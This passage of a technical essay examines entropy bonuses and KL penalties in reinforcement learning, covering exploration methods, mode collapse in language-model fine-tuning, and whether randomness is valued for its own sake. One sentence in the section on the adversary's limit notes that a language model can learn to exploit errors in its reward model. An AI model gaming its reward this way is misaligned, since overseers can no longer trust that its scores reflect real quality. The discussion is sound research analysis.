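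The test problem counts against Levine's claim that a natural exploration strategy is one of the framework's attractions. His derivation takes the rewards as given, however, so one could reply that it was never meant to describe ignorance of them. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the probabilities can serve as dummy variables in a calculation, and that algorithms of this kind perform very well where exploration is easy.

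The criticism also applies to the courier robot. The robot knows both rewards, so its probability that the left corridor is better is 1. Inferring which action is best would therefore give it no reason to randomize.

### Optimism about the unknown

K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018, changes the inference so that it takes account of ignorance. Where soft Q-learning uses the average of an action's possible values, K-learning uses

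α log E[ exp(Q/α) ]

with the average taken over the agent's beliefs about Q. It also chooses α itself, by minimizing its own optimistic estimate of how much reward is available. In the test problem with 100 actions, this gives α = 0.13 and values action 2 at 1.91 instead of 0. After one try the agent knows the answer, the best temperature drops to zero, and the policy becomes deterministic.

The formula is the same soft maximum that made exact conditioning overvalue the gamble, but here it averages over what the agent doesn't know instead of over chance. One trial can therefore correct the optimism, whereas the agent in the earlier example would have kept gambling at bad odds forever.

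K-learning also reverses the usual direction of the KL divergence. O'Donoghue and colleagues bound D(p‖π), where p is the correct posterior over which action is best, because they argue that the usual direction would permit a policy that never tries an action that might be best. Levine chooses the usual direction, also because of how the resulting agent behaves.

Even with an unknown action, the optimal method does not randomize. Thompson sampling and K-learning randomize because they don't plan for what they might learn, which would take too much computation in most problems.

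### Why exploration needs persistence

DeepSea is a test of exploration over many steps. The agent starts in the top-left corner of an N-by-N grid and drops one row at every step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only the bottom-right cell gives a reward, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability succeeds on average once in 2ᴺ episodes, or about once in a million when N = 20. An entropy-regularized agent that has not yet found the reward does slightly worse, because it has learned only that moving right is penalized.

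O'Donoghue and colleagues found that Thompson sampling and K-learning continued to solve DeepSea as the grid grew, while soft Q-learning did not. This held whether the agents stored values in a table or used small neural networks. The table version is the fairer comparison, because in the network version both successful methods used ensembles of networks to estimate uncertainty, while soft Q-learning had a single network.

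An agent can know the correct posterior and still use it badly, as Tarbouriech and colleagues show with a chain of L states. At each state before the last, the agent can leave with zero reward or continue for a tiny negative reward. The final state is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, so continuing is the best action with probability ½ at every earlier state. An agent that chooses independently at each state, continuing with probability ½, reaches the end on average once in 2ᴸ⁻¹ episodes.

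The agent acts inconsistently when it continues for three states and then leaves, which is the wrong plan whichever value the final state has. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore compute the probability that the optimal policy visits a given state and takes a given action there. Once the agent has continued, only the +1 case is consistent with its behaviour, so it continues to the end. It tosses a coin only at the first state and reaches the final state after two episodes on average. Thompson sampling does equally well because it follows one sampled plan for the whole episode.

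### Randomness that disappears with ignorance

Computing these probabilities exactly is usually infeasible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate them with a method they call VAPOR. Let λ(s, a) be the probability that the agent visits state s and takes action a, and let σ(s, a) measure its uncertainty about the reward there. When the dynamics are known, VAPOR maximizes

Σ λ(s, a) ( E[r(s, a)] + σ(s, a) √(−2 log λ(s, a)) )

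The square root comes from choosing the best temperature τ separately for every state and action:

σ √(−2 log λ) = min over τ of ( σ²/(2τ) − τ log λ )

The term σ²/(2τ) is a bonus for uncertain rewards, and −τ log λ is an entropy term weighted by the temperature τ. The best τ is σ/√(−2 log λ), so the weight on entropy is proportional to the uncertainty σ. If all the temperatures have to be equal, VAPOR reduces to K-learning, apart from some small terms.

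Suppose the left corridor has a known value of 2, and the courier robot's belief about the right corridor's value is a normal distribution with mean 1. The table shows how often each method sends the robot down the right corridor.

| Standard deviation of belief about the right corridor | Thompson sampling | VAPOR | K-learning | Entropy bonus, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.594 | 0.269 |
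| 1 | 0.159 | 0.270 | 0.446 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.130 | 0.269 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.269 |

The Thompson sampling column gives the true probability that the right corridor is better. In all three repairs, the robot explores the right corridor while it might still be better and gives it up as evidence accumulates. The entropy bonus gives the same policy in every row.

On large DeepSea grids, VAPOR needed fewer episodes than Thompson sampling or K-learning. Tarbouriech and colleagues also tested a simplified version with neural networks on 57 Atari games. This version adds a bonus for uncertain rewards and weights the policy's entropy by uncertainty. It reached the best score of an otherwise identical agent with no entropy bonus in about half as much play, and needed about a third less play than an agent with a fixed bonus. The two changes together therefore beat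 a fixed entropy bonus even for exploration, the purpose for which practitioners most often recommend one.

### A distribution over whole policies

Tolpin repairs the derivation differently, by doing inference over deterministic policies. This requires neither optimality variables nor fixed dynamics, and it handles the hall full of worthless exits. A deterministic policy specifies an exit even if the robot never enters the hall, so every choice at the entrance belongs to the same number of policies, and the robot makes the delivery 73% of the time. But the derivation keeps the exponential link and a uniform starting weight, now on policies instead of actions. With ten ramps, only one of them good, the robot still goes the wrong way 58% of the time.

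Tolpin compared his method with soft actor-critic at α = 1 on several small problems, including grids with slippery floors. Average behaviour over 25 training runs differed most along the edges, where soft actor-critic often chose moves into the boundary and his method avoided them. Tolpin attributes soft actor-critic's choice of these moves to the entropy it gained from them.

In another test, the start was next to both a goal worth 5 and a swamp worth −5, and moves often slipped sideways. Tolpin's algorithm compares several candidate policies at a time. The inferred policy mostly stepped away from the swamp first when all the candidates faced the same slips, but often took the risky direct route when each candidate had its own. Comparing candidates with separate slips can reward a policy for being lucky, which is another form of the optimism about chance.

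In theory, Tolpin's agent keeps to the policy it has drawn, but in the experiments it draws a new action at every step from the distribution's average. As the chain of states shows, these draws can produce a plan that no single policy in the distribution would produce.

Tolpin interprets the remaining randomness as uncertainty about preferences. A small difference in reward between two policies means a weak preference and a large difference means a strong one, so the scale of the rewards has a meaning and the temperature is no longer arbitrary. Under this interpretation, the courier robot goes right 27% of the time because a reward difference of 1 leaves some doubt about which corridor its designer prefers. But if that doubt is real, the robot can average over it like any other unknown. The left corridor then has the higher expected reward, so the robot should go left every time unless it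 would learn something about the designer's wishes by going right.

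## Divergence penalties in language-model training

The inference derivation gave no good reason for a uniform prior over the courier robot's actions. People who train language models have a better candidate for the prior. A language model is a policy because, given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict a large body of text, then often fine-tune it on a reward. For chat, the reward usually comes from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer and return 1 or 0. As Taricco points out, fine-tuning on a reward starts from a model that is already trained, so that model can serve as the reference policy π₀.

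Let y be a complete response to a prompt. The objective is

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) ] − α D(π‖π₀)

This is the divergence penalty from the earlier sections, but the reference is now far from uniform.

### A posterior over responses

Define the target distribution

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/α ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/α) over all responses. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into J, as in the derivation of the softmax policy, gives

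J(π) = α log Z − α D(π‖π⋆)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the target is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity to show which distribution is the target of this kind of training.

The Bayesian interpretation comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). The earlier model π₀ is the prior, exp(r/α) is the evidence that a response is optimal, and π⋆ is the posterior. Training is then variational inference. The undue optimism about chance outcomes that exact conditioning caused does not arise here, because writing a token only adds it to the text. The problem could return when a model talks to a user or runs a program, since it cannot control the reply.

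The prior is now less arbitrary, since it contains what the model has learned about language, but the exponential and the temperature are still choices. Korbak and colleagues call the exponential the standard approach. For a model that must never swear, they mention the alternative of giving zero probability to every response with a swear word and leaving the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. They also accept that the Bayesian view helps little in choosing settings such as the temperature.

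Without the penalty, if one response has the highest reward, the policy that maximizes reward produces that response every time. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In a footnote, they concede that one might care only about the best output for a translation or a summary, but they give two reasons to keep the whole distribution anyway. The model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, and procedures that compare many samples often find a better answer than the single most probable one.

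### The adversary's limit

The robustness argument also applies to divergence penalties. In the version by Brekelmans and colleagues, the adversary can cut the reward for a single response by at most α log(1/π₀(y)). This limit is 0.01α for a response with reference probability 0.99 and 4.6α for one with reference probability 0.01.

This limit makes more sense for a language model than the uniform version did for the robot. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model can learn to exploit errors in its reward model. Such errors are plausibly larger for responses unlike those that people have judged, so a policy that moves towards responses the earlier model rarely gave would rely on less trustworthy rewards. But nothing suggests that real errors follow the exponential trade-off, or that a reward model that overrates one response will underrate another.

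### Two equally good answers

Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with a reward of 1, and the reference model gives them with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Their weights in the target are 0.99 exp(1/α) and 0.01 exp(1/α). The common factor cancels in normalization, so the optimal policy keeps the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01 at every temperature. The penalty preserves the reference model's variety without adding to it. An entropy bonus, whose reference is uniform, would give each answer a probability of 0.5.

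GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state the general rule that the odds between two responses under the target distribution equal their odds under the reference policy multiplied by exp(Δr/α), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the rare answer.

| α | Equal rewards | Rare answer worth 0.1 more |
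|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.996 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the two answers are equally likely only at α = 0.1/log 99, or about 0.022. At α = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a response that scores 0.1 more than an equally likely alternative becomes about 10⁴³ times as probable. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every response keeps a probability above zero. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that standard but will practically never be sampled.

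Low temperatures also exaggerate differences between people. Reward models usually set the gap in reward between two responses to the log odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 80% of raters prefer the first, the gap is log 4, and at α = 0.1 the target multiplies the reference odds by 4¹⁰, about a million. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard methods amplify majority preferences in this way and proposes splitting the penalty in two:

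−α D(π‖π₀) = α H(π) + α E_π[ log π₀(y) ]

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards responses to which the reference model gives high probability. Weighting the terms separately can produce more variety than the reference model has. If the second term has half the weight of the first, the 99 to 1 odds between the equally good answers become √99 to 1, or about 10 to 1, and the rare answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.09.

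### Bad target or missed target

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways fine-tuning can go wrong. The target may be a poor description of what we want, or training may fail to reach it. Researchers have since disagreed about which problem explains why fine-tuned models give less varied responses.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the target distribution. At low temperatures, the target concentrates on responses with slightly higher rewards, and when rewards are equal, a rare correct answer stays rare. Reversing the penalty to D(π₀‖π) changes the target's formula, but equally rewarded answers still keep their odds under the reference model. "Collapse" seems too strong a word for the equal-reward case, since the odds are no worse than before training.

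Their own experiment suggests that training also does not reliably reach the target distribution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of temperatures, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured, so a few presumably settled on 2, even though the target distribution never makes 2 more likely than 1.

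*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes how *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) can concentrate probability on one of several correct answers. GRPO is a common method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A correct answer that is already common appears in more samples, so it gets a larger boost and becomes even more common. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with probability 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups. If its probability falls to 0.001, it appears in fewer than 1% and has almost no chance to recover. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, one of them, determined by chance, came to dominate even when all three started out equally likely.

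Lochab and colleagues left out the KL penalty, but a weak penalty would do little to stop the policy from settling on one answer. If the policy drops the rare answer and always gives the common one, its score falls by α log(1/0.99), or about 0.01α. At α = 0.001, that is a hundred-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer. Always giving the rare answer lowers the score by 4.6α, still less than half a percent of the reward. Noise in training can easily exceed differences this small.

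Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* that reinforcement learning loses variety because it minimizes D(π‖π⋆), which lets a policy neglect parts of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues had already pointed out that the direction of the divergence makes no difference once a model matches the target exactly. Until then it matters a great deal. In the example above, D(π‖π⋆) is 0.01 for the policy that drops the rare answer, while D(π⋆‖π) is infinite.

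Kruszewski and colleagues use a target that removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones, rather than a more varied target. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the limit of π⋆ as α goes to zero. They approximate it with a family of divergences that runs between the two directions. On theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, their method solved a wider range of problems than any earlier method they compared it with. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also favours D(π⋆‖π), but calls it intractable and instead matches a target within each group of sampled responses, which can protect a rare answer only when that answer is in the group.

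### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the target itself is varied. They pick the good response z that the reference model finds most likely, and give every other good response y the reward

r(z) + α log( π₀(z)/π₀(y) )

The extra reward exactly cancels the reference model's preference. In the example with two answers, the rare answer's reward rises by α log 99, and the target distribution becomes evenly split between the two. In many runs on the task with 1 and 2, the model then learned to produce both numbers about equally often.

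Results on open-ended questions were less clear. With Qwen3-1.7B, the better of two versions of the method scored 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also raised the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 3.96 to 4.62. But a measure of variety in meaning was 0.193 for both the method and GRPO, below the original model's 0.220.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that maximizing expected reward creates a pressure toward mode collapse, which a KL penalty only counteracts. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, which trains the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. That probability must be treated as a constant during each update. Otherwise the expected value of the divided reward is the same for every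 policy that can produce all the outcomes, and there is nothing to maximize.

Lochab and colleagues defend an even split between the two correct answers on grounds of robustness. If a later change makes one of them unusable, and we don't know in advance which, an even split still succeeds half the time, while the reference odds guarantee only a 1% success rate. The KL penalty corresponds to a different adversary, which alters rewards within a limit set by π₀ instead of disabling answers, and the two adversaries lead to different policies for the same question.

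They also claim that the even split is the unique optimum under a small enough entropy bonus. This is true only in the limit of zero temperature, because at any positive temperature the softmax policy also gives wrong answers some probability. Their training method avoids the problem by penalizing unevenness among correct answers only. On models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, it raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems.

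### Where the variety goes

The penalty can only preserve variety that the reference model still has, and much of it may already be gone. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks at each stage of training, sampling 16 responses per prompt and measuring how much they differed in meaning. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example responses. *Direct preference optimization* fits a KL-penalized objective to pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The figures show the change in diversity as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

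| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Reinforcement learning reduced diversity only slightly on average, even though Karouzos and colleagues report that this stage had no KL penalty in Think. They attribute the larger early loss in Think to its training examples, which came from only two other models. On school mathematics problems, however, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original diversity from Instruct. RL-Zero's high diversity consists partly of wrong answers, since it was right in 49–61% of first attempts on those problems, against 93% for Think.

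A KL penalty towards the supervised fine-tuned Think model would keep the policy close to a distribution that has already lost most of its variety.

### Entropy bonuses in training for reasoning

When developers train models on problems with checkable answers, the entropy of the next token often drops sharply early on. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula to this pattern:

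R = −a exp(H) + b

R is performance, H is entropy, and a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, and stops at b − a when entropy reaches zero. To slow the fall in entropy, the researchers restricted updates on the tokens that contributed most to it. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary for a software library, reports that the better variant raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model.

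A direct entropy bonus has proved harder to use. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained without trouble at a coefficient of 0.001, but at 0.005 its entropy exploded by step 40. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that moderate bonuses improved accuracy on harder problems and reduced it on easier ones, while a coefficient of 0.1 made accuracy drop suddenly on both. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports that a bonus could turn the policy into a uniform distribution over tokens.

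Several papers attribute the entropy bonus's problems in language-model training to the number of possible tokens and the length of responses. According to *TRE* (2026), a model chooses among about 150,000 tokens at each step, and one bad choice can ruin a chain of reasoning. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being such an error, a 1,000-token response has a 37% chance of containing none, and a 5,000-token response has a 0.7% chance. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) adds that good responses are rare among the possible ones, and applies the bonus to a reduced set of tokens.

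The explosion at a coefficient of 0.005 looks like a failure of training, since the objective alone does not explain it. If the bonus is the average entropy per token, its maximum is 0.005 × log 150,000, or about 0.06, while a correct answer earns 1. A model that solves more than 6% of its problems would therefore score lower if it switched to random text. At a coefficient of 0.1, the maximum bonus is 1.19, and random text would score higher than perfect answers.

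In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus, so a model can improve without using up its entropy. But entropy did not reliably predict performance. Its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.09 on one mathematics benchmark and −0.89 on a coding benchmark. A small fixed bonus also made the model less overconfident, while a negative one made it more so.

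*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) adds newer evidence against entropy as a goal. It compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in the standard MATH500 test. One of the two methods that Cui and colleagues proposed had the best average at 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion its MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. The paper concludes that overall entropy is an ambiguous diagnostic and should not be maximized as an objective.

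Part of the difficulty is that token entropy differs from variety of solutions. Taricco notes that a model can spread probability over many wordings while solving every problem the same way. It can also put nearly all its probability on one token at most positions and still choose between several methods at a few important points.

### Reasons for wanting variety

Researchers working on reasoning mostly want entropy for exploration. Jin and colleagues want models to keep trying new lines of reasoning during training instead of settling early on a poor one. Cui and colleagues want exploration to continue as developers use more computing power for training. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy to get past performance plateaus by giving stronger updates to tokens where the model's predictions are uncertain. Taricco points out that this method uses entropy only as a signal for where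 to learn and does not maximize it.

Others want variety after training. Lochab and colleagues want several attempts at a problem to cover more of the possible solutions. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a model to produce a varied set of candidates for a later search, and values each candidate by how much it improves the best score in the set. GX-Chen and colleagues give the widest range of reasons, including engaging users in creative writing, discovering new knowledge, and representing uncertainty between competing hypotheses.

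## Whether the derivations show that variety is only a means

Researchers who reward variety in language models do so for several reasons, from exploration during training to more engaging stories afterwards. The two derivations might seem to settle what an entropy term is for, because each starts from an aim that concerns only reward. The argument would go like this:

1. We can derive the entropy term from an aim that mentions only reward, by adding an adversary or by conditioning on optimality.
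2. If we can derive a term from an aim, the term matters only for the sake of that aim.
3. The randomness therefore expresses no liking for variety.

The weak point of the argument is premise 2. Premise 1 is correct as algebra, although the robustness derivation needs a permitted set of alterations in addition to the reward, and the control-as-inference derivation needs a uniform prior in addition to it.

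A derivation gives a reason someone could have for doing something, but only facts about that person can show whether it is their reason, or their only one. Suppose a doctor proves that anyone who wants a long life should walk for an hour a day. The proof doesn't show why a particular neighbour walks, since she may simply enjoy it.

Premise 2 also proves too much, since it implies that an agent whose whole objective is variety places no value on variety. If every reward is zero, the objective contains only entropy, like that of the agent that roamed four rooms for the sake of its future options. The reward theorem still applies, with an adversary who replaces each zero with −log q(a), and so premise 2 applies too.

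### Duality in the other direction

The theorem that gives every convex penalty an adversary doesn't depend on why someone chose the penalty. Economists have studied this in models of people whose choices look random. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, describe a person who picks the probabilities p(x) that maximize

Σₓ ( p(x) u(x) − c(p(x)) )

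where u(x) is the utility of option x and c is a convex function that may reward randomizing. The entropy bonus is the case c(p) = α p log p.

They prove that this person chooses exactly like someone playing against a hostile Nature, who adds an amount εₓ to the utility of each option. Nature wants the person's total to be low, but making εₓ small has a cost φ(εₓ), which the person gains. The person's score is then

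min over ε of ( Σₓ p(x) ( u(x) + εₓ ) + Σₓ φ(εₓ) )

Nature incurs the penalty φ(εₓ) whether or not the person takes option x, so a low εₓ is worthwhile only for options the person takes often. This gives the person a reason to spread their choices across the options. For the entropy bonus, φ(ε) is α exp(−ε/α) and Nature's best choice of εₓ is −α log p(x), which Eysenbach and Levine's adversary also adds to a reward.

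The equivalence holds in both directions. Suppose a warehouse manager likes to see both corridors in use for its own sake, and adds log p + log(1 − p) to the courier robot's expected reward, where p is the probability of going left. The robot then goes left with probability 0.618. By duality, there is an equivalent problem in which an adversary alters the rewards, although the manager never had one in mind. The adversary adds 1/0.618 = 1.618 to the left reward and 1/0.382 = 2.618 to the right, making both corridors worth 3.618. We can therefore describe the manager's taste as a precaution against altered rewards without changing the formula or the robot's behaviour.

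The inference derivation is just as easy to add afterwards. Someone who values entropy for its own sake, and weights it by a temperature α, can define the probability of optimality as exp(r/α), start from a uniform prior and derive the objective they already had.

Economists interpret the same formula differently. Fudenberg and colleagues offer both the hostile Nature and regret as interpretations. In the regret interpretation, the person worries that an option she passes up will turn out to be the best. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, say that the formula gives a person "an intrinsic incentive to randomize".

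### Ends that depend on something else

Premise 2 resembles a mistake that Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, finds in much of moral philosophy. People who equate final value with intrinsic value conclude that a thing that is good only because it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure.

The value of something can depend on a condition without the thing being a means to that condition. I wouldn't walk in the woods if I found it unpleasant, but I may still go for the sake of the walk rather than the pleasure. Similarly, the manager might enjoy varied routes only while both corridors are safe, without varying them to stay safe. So even if a derivation showed that randomness is worth having only when the rewards are uncertain, we could not conclude that anyone wants it merely as protection.

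Korsgaard also defends a view she finds in Kant, that rational choice can make a thing good as an end. She defends it against G. E. Moore's view that whether a thing is good as an end does not depend on anyone's interest in it. If the Kantian view is right, variety could become an end because someone chose it as one, but we could not tell from the entropy formula whether anyone had.

Even if we can't tell a motive from a formula, we can often find it by changing the circumstances. If trains became free, someone who bought tickets to travel would stop buying them, while someone who collected tickets would continue. We can also change the courier robot's circumstances and compare the behaviour that maximizes its objective with the behaviour that different motives would produce.

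### Removing the uncertainty

Suppose warehouse staff check the records and confirm that the left corridor is worth exactly 2 and the right one exactly 1. A designer who added the bonus only as protection against mistaken rewards should then set α to zero, since there is nothing left to protect against. But confirming the rewards doesn't change the objective, so at α = 1 its optimal policy still sends the robot right 26.9% of the time.

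K-learning and VAPOR do adjust the randomness as uncertainty changes, because their formulas tie the two together. With a fixed temperature, any such adjustment is up to the designer. The inference derivation assumes the rewards are known, so it has no uncertainty about them to remove.

If a designer lowers α after checking the rewards, that is evidence that the bonus was a precaution. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Korsgaard argues, people can value something as an end but only under certain conditions. For example, some people enjoy tossing a coin to choose a restaurant as an end in itself, but only when they can't tell which restaurant is better. A designer who leaves α alone doesn't necessarily like variety either, since the bonus may still be helping the program to learn.

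### Listing an action twice

Now suppose that the robot's control panel gets a second button for the right corridor. It does exactly the same as the first, so no new delivery is possible. The entropy-regularized policy nevertheless changes, because it counts buttons. At α = 1, the right corridor's share rises from 0.269 to

2 exp(1)/( exp(2) + 2 exp(1) ) = 0.424

| Buttons on the panel | Deliveries by the right corridor | Expected reward | Entropy-regularized score |
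|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 0.269 | 1.731 | 2.313 |
| Left, right twice | 0.424 | 1.576 | 2.551 |
| Left, right ten times | 0.786 | 1.214 | 3.543 |
| Left twice, right | 0.155 | 1.845 | 2.862 |
| Left, right, "toss a coin" | 0.340 | 1.660 | 2.680 |

Someone who liked varied deliveries would have no reason to want this change, because the second button doesn't make deliveries more varied. Nor would a designer who feared errors in the corridors' rewards, because both buttons lead to the same corridor and so share any error in its reward. The bonus rewards unpredictability about which button the robot presses, which doesn't matter to either of them.

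The last row of the table adds a button that picks a corridor by a fair coin toss. The robot could already do this by mixing the other two buttons. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' model, randomness has "a purely instrumental value", so they show that a person who randomizes only to get a better distribution of outcomes should ignore such an addition, except in how they break ties. For the entropy-regularized robot, however, adding the button raises the share of deliveries sent to the right from 26.9% to 34%.

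A designer can repair this by using a divergence penalty and giving the two right-hand buttons a prior of ¼ each, which restores the share of 0.269. But the designer has to know which buttons do the same thing. The original result is defensible if someone typed in a separate reward for each button, because each entry could contain its own mistake and spreading choices over both buttons would be a precaution.

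### Taking turns

A person who wants varied dinners avoids what she ate yesterday rather than rolling dice every evening. The robot could similarly alternate strictly between the corridors if its state records which one it used last. Each action it takes then has probability 1 given that state, so alternating gets no entropy bonus.

At α = 1, alternation scores 1.5 per delivery, "always left" scores 2 and the coin toss scores 2.193, so alternation ranks last. But alternation uses both corridors in every pair of consecutive deliveries, while the coin toss repeats the previous corridor half the time. On average, the coin toss uses only one corridor in one out of every eight runs of four deliveries. This ranking would be hard to explain if the aim were variety in what happens.

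The ranking makes sense if the aim is to be unpredictable. An adversary who changes the rewards before each delivery can exploit alternation as easily as "always left", because both make the next corridor predictable. But unpredictability has no advantage against an error that stays fixed. Suppose one corridor is worth 2 and the other 1, but the robot doesn't know which. Alternating earns exactly 3 from every two deliveries. Choosing each corridor by coin toss also earns 3 on average, but a quarter of the time it earns only 2. For this kind of error, the objective gives a bonus only to the riskier method.

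The result therefore counts against one kind of liking for variety, but not every kind. Someone could value unpredictability as an end, for example in a game opponent, and the entropy bonus would then reward roughly what they value.

### Switching the randomness off

The practice of evaluating a deterministic version of a trained policy made Eysenbach and Levine doubt the exploration argument. It is also evidence about designers' motives, because a designer who valued varied behaviour in the finished robot would not remove the randomness before using it.

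This supports the conclusion that variety is a means, but it doesn't support the argument from the derivations. At α = 1, switching to the robot's most likely action turns the softmax policy into "always left". The policy's worst case over the divergence set then drops from 1.620 to 1.307, so the designer loses the original guarantee. The switch also discards the posterior from the inference derivation. A designer who makes the switch probably wanted randomness for learning, which neither derivation addresses.

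In the pendulum and hopper experiments, randomness during training served as practice for later disturbances, so it was a means there too, though a different one from that in the reward theorem.

There are two reasons for caution. A researcher may evaluate the deterministic version simply because the benchmark measures only reward, so this choice is weak evidence of how anyone would use the policy. Some designers also keep the randomness, for example to get several different attempts at a problem from a language model.

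### People who prefer to toss a coin

An agent can want to randomize without being confused. People who face the same choice several times often answer differently. One explanation is that their tastes fluctuate or they make mistakes. Machina (1985), in *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries*, suggested another. A person with perfectly stable preferences may like a mixture of two lotteries better than either one, and will then randomize on purpose. Such a person violates expected utility theory, the standard account on which a mixture can never be better than its best component.

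Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues built an axiomatic theory from this idea. Their agent ranks the distributions of prizes she could produce by mixing the available options, and picks the best. They stress that she doesn't value randomization for itself. So randomness is a means even in this leading theory of deliberate randomization, but the agent wants it for a reason that simple reward maximization can't express.

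The theory also predicts behaviour that an entropy bonus cannot produce. Suppose the courier robot has a third exit, a side door that is always worth 1.4. One of the left and right corridors is worth 2 and the other 1, but the robot does not know which. A robot that judges policies by their worst case tosses a coin between left and right, which guarantees an expected value of 1.5, and never uses the side door. If the right corridor closes, going left guarantees only 1, so the robot always takes the side door. The left corridor's share falls from one half to zero because the robot can no longer randomize between the two corridors.

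An entropy-regularized robot with average rewards of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.4 does the opposite. At α = 1, closing the right corridor raises the left corridor's share from 0.344 to 0.525. Removing an option from a softmax over fixed rewards always raises the shares of the rest. Economists call a choice rule *regular* if removing an option never lowers the probability of another. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their agent must violate regularity in some case unless she randomizes only between options she finds equally good. The model of Fudenberg and colleagues is always regular. So although an entropy-regularized agent guards against an adversary, it doesn't combine options as a person hedging between them would.

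Whether people randomize on purpose is an empirical question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review a decade of experiments in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*. In their own experiment, 71% of participants gave different answers even when they knew they were being asked the same question several times in a row. In another, 53% let a free coin flip decide for them. When a flip cost money, 29% of participants still chose to use it.

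In an experiment that Agranov and Ortoleva describe, about a third of participants chose to flip a coin between €7.50 for themselves and €5 each for themselves and another person. When both options were only for themselves, such as money or a mug, 6% chose the coin flip. Early results also suggest that people who like randomizing over gains dislike it over losses. A general taste for coin flips would not explain either pattern. Most of these people seem to want something else from the coin, such as a fair outcome or relief from a hard choice, or to enjoy flipping it only in certain conditions.

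Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, doubt that deliberate randomization explains much of people's inconsistency. They found that people are most inconsistent when two options are almost equally good, as we would expect if they judge values noisily. When all the payoffs were halved, which brings the options closer in value, participants chose a free coin flip more often. Halving the courier robot's rewards similarly raises its probability of taking the worse corridor from 0.269 to 0.378.

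In their third experiment, 56 of the 221 participants, or about 25%, took a costly coin flip at least once, compared with 29% in Agranov and Ortoleva's study. Participants took a costly flip in only 4.5% of choices, but that figure isn't comparable with the 29%, which counts people. Both studies seem to show that a sizeable minority will occasionally pay to randomize.

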